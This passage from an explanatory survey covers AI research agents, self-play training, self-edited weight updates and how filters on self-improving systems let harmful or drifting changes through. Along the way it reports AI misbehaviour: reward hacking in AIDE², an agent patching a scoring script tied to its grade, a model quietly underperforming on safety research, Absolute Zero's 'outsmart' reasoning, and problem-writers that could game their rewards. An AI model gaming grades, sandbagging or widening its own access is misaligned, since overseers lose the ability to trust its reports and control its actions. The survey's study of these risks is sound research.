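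To test for cause and effect, the researchers kept the model fixed and changed the prompt. Their normal agents are told to vary their ideas and to move from simple drafts to complex ones. The altered agents received neither instruction and were asked for ideas similar to the earlier drafts. They performed worse. This is better evidence than the correlation, but the altered prompt also removed the request for complex drafts, which could have lowered scores even if diversity had no effect.

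Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *FML-bench*, found no such link. They ran six research agents on 18 tasks, three times each, for 324 runs of 100 steps. All six used GPT-5.4 and the same code editor, so the agents differed only in how they decided what to try. To measure diversity, they grouped similar versions of the whole codebase, using a numerical comparison like ShinkaEvolve's, and divided the number of groups by the number of working steps. This measure had a correlation of 0.012 with final performance, with a p-value of 0.82.

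| | Audran-Reiss and colleagues | Zou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What had to differ | The kind of model the agent planned to train | The code of the whole project |
| When | The first drafts | Every working step |
| Starting point | No solution | Working research code |
| Language models | Six, then one in the prompt experiment | One |
| Outcome | Share of attempts that won a medal | Improvement on the starting code |

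Both results could be right. An agent that starts with nothing may pick an approach that can never win a medal, and varied drafts reduce that risk. An agent that starts with working code and can edit only certain files has less need for variety, and each new direction uses steps that could have refined the last one. OpenEvolve had the most varied code on FML-bench, but it stayed closest to the starting code and finished fourth.

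FML-bench is also a weak test of whether diversity helps on a given task. The correlation pools all 18 tasks, and average improvement ranged from about 0.01 on some tasks to 0.89 on another. Such large differences between tasks could obscure a modest effect within each one. The same problem affects the measures that did reach significance. Performance correlated at 0.115 with the farthest distance an agent travelled from the starting code, and at −0.140 with the number of directions it explored. Zou and colleagues tested twelve measures, and neither of these correlations would remain significant after a standard correction for that many tests.

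A greedy agent did best on tasks where many small edits helped but often got stuck where few did. In a follow-up experiment, Zou and colleagues built an agent that starts out greedy and switches to several parallel branches when its score stops rising. The new agent averaged 0.208, compared with 0.193 for the best of the original six. They designed it after seeing results on the same tasks, so the small lead needs confirming on other tasks, but it fits the idea that variety helps mostly once the current approach stops producing improvements.

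### Original, feasible and repeated ideas

Other studies judge the ideas themselves. In the best-known, by Si and colleagues, experts compared research ideas from people and from a language-model agent, and rated the agent's ideas as more novel but slightly less feasible. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) notes that the agent's advantage narrowed once researchers had carried out the ideas.

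*Ground, Iterate, Trace* (Yu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) compared Si and colleagues' agent with four other ways of producing ideas, across 40 scientific topics. Three language models scored each idea from 1 to 10 and judged how much the five ideas for each topic differed from one another. These are the results when GPT-5.4 generated the ideas.

| Method | Originality | Feasibility | Difference between ideas |
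|---|---|---|---|
| One plain prompt | 6.38 | 4.38 | 6.15 |
| Si and colleagues' agent | 7.16 | 4.37 | 7.97 |
| The AI Scientist | 4.69 | 7.90 | 6.19 |
| The AI Scientist-v2 | 6.13 | 6.02 | 7.11 |
| Yu and colleagues' agent | 6.75 | 4.97 | 8.28 |

The AI Scientist and its successor, which carry out whole research projects, produced the most feasible ideas. Two methods built on the same language model differed by 3.5 points in feasibility, so the procedure around a model strongly affects what the model proposes. The scores are rough, because the judges' originality ratings correlated with those of human experts at only 0.36 to 0.38.

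Yu and colleagues' agent builds a map of problems, methods and results from published papers and must develop its ideas through explicit operators. One operator takes two items that no paper connects and requires the agent to propose a new concept linking them. These operators leave a record of where an idea came from, but the experiments did not show that they consistently produced better ideas than free-form revision. When the same program carried out ideas from different sources, this agent's ideas still had the highest win rate of any AI method on both sets of tasks.

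Adding agents to a group doesn't necessarily produce more ideas. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) had groups of agents discuss a topic and write a research proposal, 50 times for each of 20 topics. They measured the effective number of different ideas, which counts near-copies as roughly one idea. Divided by group size, this was 1.03 for groups of three and 0.47 for groups of seven, so four extra agents raised the total only from about 3.1 to about 3.3.

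The roles in the prompt made a larger difference. Groups of agents playing junior researchers reached 8.1 effective ideas, compared with 4.7 for groups playing experts from different fields. Chen and colleagues also report that models trained more heavily to follow human preferences gave less varied ideas without a matching gain in quality.

*AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) found that, by one measure, AI ideas were spread 7.5 percent less widely than human papers from the same research areas, which is a modest difference. Different language models and agents also tended to explore overlapping parts of each area, so a laboratory can't count on a second model to produce ideas that the first one misses.

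Training can improve a model's ideas. *Learning to Ideate for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) splits the work between one agent that suggests ideas and one that writes the code. Reinforcement learning on the small model that suggested ideas raised the pair's score on unseen MLE-bench tasks from 53.2 to 58.4. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), Si and colleagues trained a model on the measured results of its ideas. Its reasoning quickly became shorter. When they added a reward for diversity, the similarity between its ideas stayed steady instead of rising.

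### AIDE²: a research agent as the thing to improve

The agents so far looked for better models or better research code. Srikanth and colleagues, at the company Weco, applied the same method to the code of a research agent. Their system, AIDE², has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent works on tasks in machine learning, algorithm design and the design of other agents. In the outer loop, another research agent rewrites the first one:

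1. The outer agent reads the earlier versions and their grades, and proposes a rewrite of the best version so far.
2. The rewritten agent works on every task with a fixed budget in dollars. It sees only public scores and chooses one solution per task to submit.
3. The system scores those solutions on private data and averages the results to give the agent's grade.
4. The rewrite becomes the new best version if its grade is higher than all earlier ones.

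Because the budget is fixed, a rewrite can't win simply by spending more. Testing a candidate costs far more than proposing one, so Srikanth and colleagues used a strong model, Claude Opus 4.7, for the proposals and a cheaper one, Gemini 3 Flash, inside every agent they tested.

The starting agent was a simplified AIDE graded 0.703. Over eight days, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites. The system accepted seven, at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85, and the grade rose to 0.778. Weco's production agent, which people had developed over two years, was graded 0.749.

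AIDE²'s seven acceptances are weaker evidence than they seem. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* calculated that random error alone can produce about 4.2 acceptances in 99 attempts. Two more runs accepted two and four rewrites, so the three runs averaged 4.3.

Tests on new tasks provide better evidence. Srikanth and colleagues tested the starting agent, the final agent and the production agent on four benchmarks that had not been used for selection.

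| Benchmark | Starting agent | Final agent | Production agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming contests (contest score) | 1,536 | 1,790 | 1,511 |
| MLE-bench (share of people beaten) | 0.678 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
| Weather forecasting (gain in skill) | 0.262 | 0.793 | 0.404 |
| FML-bench (improvement) | 15.0% | 19.9% | 19.6% |

The final agent beat its starting point on all four. Its lead over the production agent was clear on programming contests but within the margin of error on MLE-bench and FML-bench. Its rate of reward hacking on a separate set of tasks also fell, from 55 to 32 percent, although the grade did not measure it.

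Several of the accepted changes altered how the inner agent chooses its next experiment. The starting agent always tried to improve its best solution. The final agent labels each draft with one of five strategies, such as "conservative" or "ensemble", and divides its effort among the strategies according to past results. Every five steps, it also develops the best solution under a different strategy. The final agent gives the language model a short summary instead of the full history, which cut the typical prompt to a seventh of its former length on MLE-bench and to about a fiftieth on two other benchmarks. Srikanth and colleagues could not tell which changes produced the gains, or whether some of the new code had any effect.

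The final agent includes a patch to one task's scoring script, which used to crash whenever a single case failed. The patch fixed a real fault, but it shows that the search space included code that affects the private grade. Some of the rise may also come from the repaired scoring.

AIDE² is recursive in a limited sense. Each accepted version became the starting point for the next rewrite, but Weco's production agent proposed all 99 rewrites, and that agent's code never changed. For the gains to compound, an evolved agent would have to make better proposals than the agent that produced it.

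Srikanth and colleagues tested this directly by running two sets of new searches from the version accepted at step 47. That evolved agent proposed the rewrites in one set, and the production agent proposed them in the other. Each set had three runs of 50 steps. The average final grades were 0.780 with the evolved agent and 0.782 with the production agent. The evolved agent got close to its final level after about 20 steps instead of 40, but the runs varied too much for the researchers to say that either proposer was better. An agent can therefore get better at research tasks without getting measurably better at rewriting research agents. The transferred hyperagents showed a clear gain in rewriting ability, but they started from agents that scored zero.

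### Who chooses what to try

People still take part in most changes at the leading laboratories. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code but that a human still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes, according to Decrypt's article that month, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*

The figure combines two kinds of work, deciding what to test and writing the code. If a researcher asks a model to test whether a lower learning rate helps on long documents, and the model writes all 400 lines of code, the person still decided what to test. In another case, the model might think of the experiment and the person might only make a small correction. Anthropic's estimate that its models lead about a quarter of its research and development comes closer to measuring who makes the decisions, but it is the company's own judgement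 and depends on what counts as leading.

FML-bench shows how much the decisions can matter when the coding stays the same. Its six agents shared a language model and a code editor, but their average improvement ranged from 0.132 to 0.193. In AIDE², a program made the decisions and wrote the code, while people chose the tasks, the budgets, the two language models and the agent that proposed the rewrites.

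A person who chooses every experiment still leaves much to the model, because a one-line request can involve hundreds of choices about data, settings and how to handle failures. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its GPT-6 Astra model had done worse work on some safety research without disclosing this.

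## Self-play and self-made training material

Research agents mostly change code, not the language model's weights. In self-play, whatever a system proposes can change its weights. It may propose moves in a game, problems to practise on, or text for its next weight update.

### How AlphaZero proposes moves

The classic example of self-play is DeepMind's program AlphaZero. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how it learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go from the rules alone.

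AlphaZero's neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each legal move, known as the prior, along with an estimate of the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Before each move in training, a tree search runs 800 simulations. At every position it passes through, a simulation follows the move with the highest

priority = Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

P is the move's prior, Q is its average value so far, n and N count the tries of this move and of all moves in the position, and c controls exploration. The rule is similar to the one Toledo and colleagues tried for research agents, but here the network's expectations, through P, also affect which moves the search tries. The rule comes from AlphaZero's predecessor, AlphaGo Zero.

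Suppose a position has three legal moves, with priors of 0.7 for A, 0.299 for B and 0.001 for C. A and B are each worth 0.1, while C nearly wins and is worth 0.9. An untried move starts with a Q of zero, so C's value doesn't affect its priority until the search tries it. With c at 1, A and B still have priorities of about 0.14 after 800 simulations. C's priority is 0.001 × 28.3, or about 0.03, so the search has never tried it. The search would first try C after about 12,000 simulations, 15 times its limit of 800.

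To make such discoveries possible, AlphaZero adds random noise to the priors at the root of the tree, the current board position. AlphaGo Zero's mixture was three quarters prior and one quarter noise. If C receives 40 percent of the noise, its prior rises to about 0.1 and the search tries it after about a dozen simulations. If every simulation through C returns 0.9, C ends up with about 770 of the 800 visits.

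Those visit counts become the network's next training target. Apart from a small term that discourages large weights, training minimises

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

where z is the game's actual result, v is the network's estimate of it, π(a) is move a's share of the visits and p(a) is its prior. C's target is now 0.96, so in similar positions later on, the network will propose it without help from noise. The noise applies only at the root, however. A brilliant reply three moves deep with a tiny prior can stay hidden until a game reaches that position.

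In chess, AlphaZero trained on 44 million of its own games in nine hours, using thousands of specialised processors. It then played 100 games against Stockfish, the 2016 computer champion, without losing. AlphaZero examined only 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million, but its network made up for the slower search by proposing which moves to consider.

AlphaGo Zero replaced its best network with a newly trained one only if the new one won at least 55 percent of the games between them. AlphaZero also dropped this test and continually updated a single network, but it still won 60 of 100 games against a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days. Skipping the test was probably safe because the rules of Go score every game correctly, and because repeated mistakes make the program lose games to an equally strong opponent.

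### Models that write their own exercises

A language model learning to reason has no game to play, so it needs a supply of problems. In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), one model both writes programming puzzles and solves them. For most puzzles, it writes a program and an input, and Python runs the program to get the output, so the answer is right even if the model couldn't have worked it out. The model then has to predict the output, find an input that would produce it, or reconstruct a program from examples. For example, if the program sorts a list and removes duplicates, and the output is [1, 4], then [4, 1, 4] is a correct input.

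The system rejects programs that crash, use certain risky packages or give different outputs on two runs. Its only starting example was a program that returns its input unchanged.

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to mathematics questions, using two copies of one model. One copy, the solver, answers each question ten times, and the system treats the most common answer as correct, with no outside check.

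Software offers harder training material. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, trained a 32-billion-parameter model to plant bugs in real software projects and then repair them. To plant a bug, the model explores a project, works out how to run its tests, and removes or alters code so that some of them fail. It then deletes or weakens the tests that would reveal the damage. In the repair role, the model receives the damaged project and the tests that were deleted or weakened, and has to make all the tests pass again.

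Before the solver sees a bug, the system confirms that tests which used to pass now fail. It also restores the changed files one at a time and checks that at least one failing test passes again each time, to ensure that every changed file contributes to the bug. When a repair attempt fails, the half-repaired project can become a new exercise. These bugs look more like the mistakes programmers make than a missing block of code does.

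After this training, the share of tasks the model solved rose by 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 points on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. The model also did better than the same model trained on problem descriptions and tests that came from people. Both benchmarks describe bugs in ordinary English, which the self-play exercises never did.

### Paying for problems of the right difficulty

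A solver learns little from problems it always or never solves. All three systems therefore base the problem-writer's reward on the solve rate p, the share of the solver's attempts that succeed.

| System | Reward for a valid problem | p = 0 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.3 | p = 0.5 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | 1 − p, but 0 at the extremes | 0 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0 |
| R-Zero | 1 − 2·\|p − ½\| | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
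| Planted bugs | 1 − 1.8p, but −0.8 at the extremes | −0.8 | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.1 | −0.8 |

R-Zero pays most for a problem the solver gets right half the time. In R-Zero, p is really the share of answers that agree with the most common one, so with ten answers it can't fall below 0.1. The other two pay more for harder problems, as long as somebody solves them at least once. That does not make a nearly impossible problem the best choice, because a few attempts can't distinguish it from an impossible one. Wei and colleagues give the solver eight attempts at each bug, so the expected reward for a bug with a true solve rate of p is

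1 − 1.8p − 1.8(1 − p)⁸

This is highest when p is about 0.26.

The reward for writing training material had a fairly small effect. When Zhao and colleagues stopped training the puzzle-writing role and only prompted it, the average score fell from 46.8 to 45.4. When they kept training it but stopped showing it earlier puzzles, the score fell to 43.8. Wei and colleagues replaced their difficulty reward with one that only checked whether a bug was valid, and results hardly changed. They suggest that a single noisy number carries too little information about what made a bug hard. The instructions for writing bugs had a clearer effect. A plain request for bugs produced trivial one-line changes, such as setting a variable to 1 instead of 0. The best results came from a mixture of prompts that asked for large deletions or for the reversal of old fixes in the project's history.

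R-Zero is a partial exception. For a model with 4 billion parameters, questions from an untrained question writer raised the average mathematics score from 42.6 to 45.0, and questions from a trained one raised it to 49.9. An 8-billion-parameter model went from 48.6 to 52.1 with an untrained writer and to 53.7 with a trained one, so most of its gain came without training the writer. Perhaps the larger model already wrote suitable questions.

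### SEAL and the choice of what to learn

A model can also propose the material for a particular weight update. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) present a system called SEAL and call such a proposal a self-edit. A model in SEAL writes text or settings, and ordinary training uses them to change the weights, whereas Fan and colleagues had models write new weight values directly.

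In the main experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model reads a short passage and writes a list of the passage's implications, called a self-edit. The system trains a copy of the model on the passage and the list, using a small set of added weights. The copy then answers questions without seeing the passage. The system tries five self-edits for each passage and trains the original model to write more like the one that led to the best answers. Each self-edit takes 30 to 45 seconds to test. One round covers 50 passages, so its 250 tests would take two to three hours if run one after another.

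| What the model trained on | Correct answers, one passage | Correct answers, 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| The passage and its own implications, before SEAL | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| The passage and implications from GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| The passage and its own implications, after SEAL | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Training on the passage alone barely helped, so the form of the material mattered a lot. After two rounds of practice, the small model wrote better training material for itself than the much larger GPT-4.1 did, and further rounds added little.

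In a second experiment, a 1-billion-parameter model chose how to train on visual puzzles from ARC, a test of abstract reasoning. It picked from a menu that included rotating the examples and changing the learning rate. Its choices led to a correct answer 72.5 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent before SEAL. The test had only eight puzzles with five self-edits each, so successes rose from 8 to 29 out of 40. The researchers had selected puzzles that the model could solve with the right settings, and a configuration designed by people solved them all.

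In SEAL, the model's accuracy on earlier passages fell as it learned new ones. The reward measured only what the model learned from the current passage, so a self-edit that damaged older knowledge could still earn a high reward. Text that a model writes for its own training may also carry traits that no reader would notice.

In SEAL, the model could produce only training data and settings, which a fixed procedure then applied. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation*, a 2026 follow-up, kept this restriction, though it notes that a self-edit could in principle be any code, including code that changes the scaffold. In SEAL, people also supplied the passages and the test questions about them.

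### When the loop stops teaching

Huang and colleagues found that models of every size trained with R-Zero improved for a while and then got worse. The smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, peaked after one round, and the 4-billion-parameter model peaked after three.

One likely cause is errors in the answer key, which is set by a majority vote of the solver's own answers. Questions earn the highest reward when the solver's answers split, which is also when a majority vote is least reliable. According to VentureBeat's *Forget data labeling*, the self-made answers were right 79 percent of the time in the first round and less often later, so the solver trains on some of its own mistakes. R-Zero discards questions on which fewer than three or more than seven of the ten answers agree. This removes some ambiguous questions, but five answers can easily share the same mistake and pass the filter.

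The writer can also find one question that gets a high reward and keep producing variations of it. To discourage this, R-Zero groups questions with similar wording and subtracts each group's share of the batch from the reward. If 30 questions in a batch of 100 are near-copies, a reward of 0.6 for one of them falls to 0.3. Without the penalty, the average mathematics score dropped from 49.1 to 45.8. The penalty can miss a repeated idea that is worded differently. *Beyond Uncertainty*, a 2026 extension of R-Zero, also rewards questions on which several versions of the solver disagree.

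Wei and colleagues explain why self-play on tasks can stall even when every answer can be checked perfectly. In chess, one side's gain is the other's loss, so a player can succeed only by playing well. But a problem-writer can get its maximum reward while the solver learns nothing useful. It could set only multiplication problems and add digits whenever the solver improves, which would keep the solve rate at the ideal level while the solver practised nothing else. A writer with more freedom could add code that fails at random and hide it where nobody can find it. The researchers derived these strategies in theory and did not observe them in training. They recommend basing problems on large amounts of varied real material and stopping before the writer drifts far from its instructions.

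Even a little human material helps. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, gave R-Zero's question-writer up to five human examples at a time, drawn from 5 percent of a 232,000-example set. An 8-billion-parameter model then averaged 56.7 across nine benchmarks, against 53.7 for R-Zero and 56.0 for a model trained on the whole set. The solver also trained on the human examples, so better proposals explain only part of the gain. For software, *SWE-growth* (2026) notes that the current model may learn nothing from a valid repair task, and selects tasks on which a stronger teacher model does better than the student.

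Zhao and colleagues also report that a version of Absolute Zero built on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B occasionally produced alarming passages in its reasoning. In one, it wrote that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". The researchers call this an "uh-oh moment" and say that such systems still need oversight.

That sentence is weak evidence of a dangerous goal. The system rewards the model for puzzles that defeat a solver, so talk of outsmarting machines may be an odd description of the job, and the original Llama model might produce similar text if asked for fiendish puzzles. But the episode reveals a gap in the filter. Python checks whether a puzzle runs and whether an answer is correct, but not the reasoning, so training can reinforce such passages whenever they come with a good puzzle.

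### How correct answers crowd each other out

A self-training loop can produce less varied answers over time even if every answer it trains on is correct. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) studies a method in which one model acts as both teacher and student. The teacher is given a correct answer that the student wrote earlier, and the student trains to match the teacher's word-by-word probabilities. The answer shown is usually typical, and the teacher gives higher probability to answers that resemble it.

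Suppose a model has two correct ways to solve a problem and uses the common one k times as often as the rare one. The researchers show that after ideal training by this method, the ratio becomes

k · exp( Δ / (1 + β) )

Δ measures how much more the sample answers favour the common way, and β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to its original version. If k is 3, the split starts at 75 to 25. With a Δ of 1.39 and a β of zero, the ratio rises to 12, a split of 92 to 8. A second round with the same Δ would make it 98 to 2. Ideal reinforcement learning that kept the model similarly close to the original would leave the ratio at 3, because both ways earn the same reward.

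The researchers confirmed this in a toy problem with 100 possible actions, where two separate blocks of 25 actions earned a reward. Self-distillation converged on one block and dropped the other however strong the pull was, while reinforcement learning kept both with a pull of any strength.

They then trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to find paths through graphs with several valid routes, some shorter than others. The self-distilled model did well on its first attempt, but further attempts solved few additional graphs because it kept taking the same kind of route. When the researchers cut many of the routes, it solved none of the graphs.

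Ordinary reinforcement learning also reduces variety, partly because it can reward only what the model samples. If a model uses a correct approach 2 percent of the time and gets four attempts at a problem, there is a 92 percent chance that the approach never appears, in which case training strengthens other approaches instead.

### New solutions or better odds

TTT-Discover and ThetaEvolve showed that training the proposer during a search can make it produce good programs more often. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning can also enable a model to produce solutions it could not have produced before.

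The usual test is success within k attempts, or pass@k. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each try, its chance of at least one success in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

and pass@k is the average over many problems. Take two problems. The original model solves the first 30 percent of the time and the second 2 percent. After training, it solves the first 90 percent of the time and the second never.

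| | One attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 16% | 99.7% |
| Trained model | 45% | 50% |

Training nearly tripled the score on one attempt and halved the number of problems within reach.

Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, report this pattern in real models. Trained models solved more problems than the original models when each had one attempt, but the original models solved more when both had enough attempts. The original models could already produce the reasoning in the trained models' answers, and the range of solvable problems often shrank as training went on. Six popular training algorithms gave similar results. Learning from a stronger teacher model did add new patterns of reasoning.

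With many attempts, a model can also reach a correct answer by luck. Answers in AIME, an American mathematics competition that many of these studies use, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 64 percent chance of finding the right one within 1,024 attempts. Luck is less likely to help on programming problems, because a random program almost never passes a set of tests.

A team at Nvidia replied a few weeks later with *ProRL* (2025), short for prolonged reinforcement learning, which argued that earlier experiments had stopped too soon and covered too few kinds of problem. The team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction-following, and periodically reset the reference point that keeps the model close to an earlier version of itself. The trained model solved some problems that the original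 failed no matter how many attempts it had, and it improved most on tasks where the original was weakest.

Results from 2026 suggest that whether training extends the range of problems a model can solve depends on the training method. In experiments by Nicolicioiu and colleagues, models trained by reinforcement learning kept solving new problems as they made more attempts, while self-distilled models levelled off. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a curriculum, which controls the order of training problems, can take a model beyond its original range.

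Some evidence from self-play also supports Yue and colleagues. Lucy Wingard's *Reproducing Absolute Zero* describes a small replication in which accuracy rose by about 10 points. Most of that gain came while the model still couldn't format its own puzzles and was practising on ready-made ones. Wingard also cites findings that Qwen models, which were used for most of the self-play results here, improve even when their rewards are meaningless. Training seems to bring out abilities that these models already had. Absolute Zero raised the average score of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model by about 10 points, but that of the slightly larger Llama model by only 3.

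Part of the disagreement is about what "could not have produced" means. Under ideal reinforcement learning with a pull towards the original model, the probability of an answer y becomes proportional to

π₀(y) · exp( R(y) / β )

where π₀(y) is its original probability, R(y) is its reward and β is the strength of the pull. An answer with zero probability stays at zero. But a language model gives almost every possible text some tiny probability, so in this sense training only ever makes existing answers likelier. The same is true of AlphaZero. It began by playing at random, and a random player could in principle produce any game that AlphaZero later won. With 30 legal moves a turn, its chance of finding one particular sequence of 40 moves would be about 1 in 10⁵⁹.

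It is more useful to ask whether training reaches answers that nobody would find by sampling the original model. Suppose a problem takes five steps, and the model gets each one right 2 percent of the time. It will solve the whole problem about three times in a billion attempts, so training on this problem alone would have no solution to reward in any realistic number of attempts. If the model first practises each step separately and reaches 90 percent on each, it will solve the whole problem 59 percent of the time. This is the strongest argument for a good problem-writer, which can supply problems of middling difficulty that the solver can learn from at each stage.

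Unwanted behaviour can build up in the same way. If a behaviour depends on five habits that are each rare in the original model but rewarded during training, the trained model may propose it regularly even though a thousand samples from the original would almost certainly not contain it.

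## What a filter can and cannot change

The filter can still reject an unwanted behaviour that training has made common among a model's proposals. How much gets through depends on both how often the model proposes the behaviour and how reliably the filter rejects it.

### How much harm gets through

Suppose 1 percent of proposals are harmful, and the filter passes 20 percent of the harmful ones and 7 percent of the rest. These rates are invented, but a benchmark could well favour harmful changes like this, since tampering with a score may raise it more reliably than an honest idea does. Of 100,000 proposals, 1,000 are harmful and 200 of those pass. Of the other 99,000, 6,930 pass. The system accepts 7,130 changes, and 200 of them, or 2.8 percent, are harmful. Bayes' rule gives the general form:

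P(harmful | accepted) = h·a / [ h·a + (1 − h)·b ]

Here h is the harmful share of proposals, a is the pass rate for harmful ones and b is the pass rate for the rest. If h is 0.1 percent and the filter stays the same, about 0.29 percent of accepted changes are harmful.

The rule is simpler when written in odds:

odds of harm after filtering = odds before filtering × a/b

The filter affects the harmful share of accepted changes only through the ratio a/b, which is about 2.9 here. Lowering both pass rates tenfold, to 2 percent for harmful candidates and 0.7 percent for the rest, would leave that share unchanged, and the system would need ten times as many proposals to get the same number of accepted changes. Cutting only the pass rate for harmful candidates, from 20 to 2 percent, would lower the harmful share to 0.29 percent. A proposer that produced harmful candidates a tenth as often would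 have the same effect.

A loop accepts many changes, so small shares add up. With 2.8 percent of accepted changes harmful, the chance of at least one in 100 acceptances is

1 − (1 − 0.028)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 94 percent

At 0.29 percent, the chance of any harm in a run is about 25 percent. Both figures assume that each accepted change is equally likely to be harmful, whatever the loop accepted earlier, but real changes build on one another. If, in an extreme case, 2.8 percent of runs contained only harmful changes and the others contained none, the chance of any harm in a run would be 2.8 percent. Dependence can also increase harm, because a harmful change to the proposer may raise h in every later round.

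### Drift in traits the filter ignores

Many changes are neither plainly harmful nor plainly harmless, but they shift some trait of the system a little. Take the number of outside services that an agent can contact without asking permission. Call this number z, and let Δz be the difference between a candidate and its parent. Let A be 1 if the filter accepts the candidate and 0 if it doesn't. Then

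E[Δz | A] = E[Δz] + Cov(A, Δz) / P(A)

The left side is the average shift among accepted changes. The first term on the right is the average shift among all proposals, and the second is what the filter adds or removes. Since A is zero for every rejected candidate, the average shift among accepted ones is E[A·Δz] / P(A). The covariance is, by definition, E[A·Δz] − P(A)·E[Δz]. Solving this for E[A·Δz] and substituting into the first expression gives the formula.

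Suppose that out of 1,000 proposals, 100 add one service, 20 remove one and 880 leave the number unchanged. The average proposal adds 0.08 services. The filter passes 10 percent of the proposals that don't add a service, and the table shows the results for different pass rates among those that do.

| Pass rate for candidates that add a service | Accepted: add / remove / neither | Average shift | Expected total after 100 acceptances |
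|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 / 2 / 88 | +0.080 | +8 |
| 5% | 5 / 2 / 88 | +0.032 | +3 |
| 2% | 2 / 2 / 88 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 20 / 2 / 88 | +0.164 | +16 |

In the first row, acceptance doesn't depend on the trait, so the covariance is zero and the drift depends only on the proposer's average. A filter that is half as likely to pass these candidates slows the drift but doesn't stop it. The last row could come from a filter that never checks the number of services. If access to more services raises test scores, a filter that measures only scores will favour candidates with more access.

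The filter's term also has a limit. No correlation exceeds 1, so the filter can move the average by at most

σ · √( (1 − P(A)) / P(A) )

where σ is the standard deviation of Δz among the proposals. A filter that accepts 7 percent of candidates can shift the average by up to 3.6 standard deviations, which is a lot if proposals vary. If every proposal shifts the trait by the same amount, σ is zero and the filter can prevent the drift only by rejecting everything.

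In Rong He's simulation of the Darwin Gödel Machine, selection alone could account for the rising score. But that selection acted on benchmark results, so it would not have affected a trait unrelated to them, and any bias in how the edits changed that trait would have accumulated.

### The Price equation

Evolutionary biologists have a more general version of this formula, which George Price derived around 1970. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, writes it as

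change in the average of z = Cov(w, z) + E(w·Δz)

Here z is a parent's trait, Δz is the difference in that trait between the parent and its offspring, and w is the parent's fitness, defined as its share of the next generation divided by its share of the current one. The covariance term is the effect of selection, and the other term, transmission, is the change that comes from offspring differing from their parents.

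The filter formula is the Price equation applied to the step from candidates to accepted changes. An accepted candidate has a fitness of 1/P(A) and a rejected one has a fitness of zero. Acceptance doesn't alter a candidate, so the transmission term is zero and only the covariance remains. The proposer acts one step earlier, when it turns a parent into a candidate. The average shift it produces corresponds to the bias that mutation introduces in biology. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025) extends the equation to learning algorithms more broadly.

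In *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (2011), Frank describes a balance between improvement by selection and decay in transmission. Something similar could happen to a safeguard in a self-improving system. Suppose the average edit weakens the safeguard by one point, and the filter rejects weak versions more often the weaker they get. The safeguard will decline until selection restores one point per round, and then stay at that lower level.

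Price's equation is true by definition, and critics have compared it to saying that a football team wins by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner accepts that it predicts nothing by itself but values it as a definition of selection. The filter formula is likewise exact for one round but cannot predict the next by itself, because the proposer's average and the covariance may both change.

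### Choosing the best of n

Many loops generate several candidates and keep whichever scores highest. Suppose a single sample is bad with probability p. The best of n can be bad only if at least one of the n samples is bad, so

P(bad) ≤ 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ n·p

Choosing the best of n samples makes a bad outcome at most n times as likely as it is with a single sample. This limit holds for any scoring rule, even one that always prefers the bad option. If one sample in 1,000 is bad, the best of 64 is bad at most 6.2 percent of the time.

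The distribution as a whole moves even less than this limit suggests. Researchers measure the distance with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the logarithm of how many times likelier each output has become, over the outputs of the new system. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, give an upper bound for the best of N:

KL ≤ log N − 1 + 1/N

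For 64 samples the bound is 3.17, compared with 4.16 if every output had become 64 times more likely. Aminian and colleagues also note that the result depends on the base model giving enough probability to good answers.

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, designed a kind of agent around a limit like this. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces her idea, the quantilizer. Instead of taking the action with the highest score, the agent ranks the actions in a base distribution, such as the actions a person might take, and chooses at random from the top fraction q. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gives the exact form. Actions above the cut-off have probability

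Q(a) = D(a) / q

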